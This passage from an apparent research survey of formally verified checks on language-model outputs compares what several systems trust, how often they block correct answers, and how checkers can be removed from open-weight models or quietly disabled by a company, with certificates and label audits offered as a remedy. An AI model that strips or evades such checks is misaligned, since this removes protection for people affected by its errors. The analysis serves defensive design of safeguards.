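|---|---|---|
| RvLLM | whether the extracted facts break the rules | the rules and the model that extracts the facts |
| Koomullil's certificates | that calculations on the labels are correct | the labels and the other four components |
| *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* | whether a proposed action breaks the rules | the rules and the dictionary that turns actions into formulas |
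| Dantas and colleagues' loop | that a program meets its specification | the specification, and δ for the running time |

Users of any of these systems also have to trust the solver or proof checker and the program that acts on its verdict.

### Blocked answers and removable wrappers

The share of good answers that a system blocks matters as much as its guarantee. If Raza and Milic-Frayling's system withheld every answer it could not verify, it would answer only 22% of the law school questions and withhold correct answers to about half of them. On the benchmark where it verified the most, it would still withhold correct answers to 23% of the questions. Koomullil's system blocks a much smaller share of good answers, 6.4%, but if only 1% of answers contained a contradiction, it would block about six good answers for every bad one.

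Blocking the whole answer is often unnecessary. Koomullil proposes removing only the claims that fail, keeping the most valuable set that can still be certified, and recording what the system removed. Raza and Milic-Frayling return every answer with a label showing whether it passed verification. The guarantee then covers only the answers labelled as passing, and users can decide what to do with the others.

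Checkers are easy to remove from open-weight models. This is a serious problem for safeguards against misuse, because the people they are meant to stop have a reason to remove them. It matters less for the three properties here, which mostly benefit the person using the model. An accountant who wants to know when a client's figures conflict, for example, has no reason to remove the check. It matters more for an agent whose mistakes harm other people, because its owner may remove the check to make the agent faster.

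The checker could also be missing without users knowing, for example because a company turned it off to save money. A certificate helps because users can run the proof checker themselves and reject any response without a valid proof. But a dishonest company could still put false labels into a valid certificate, so users would also need a way to audit the labels.
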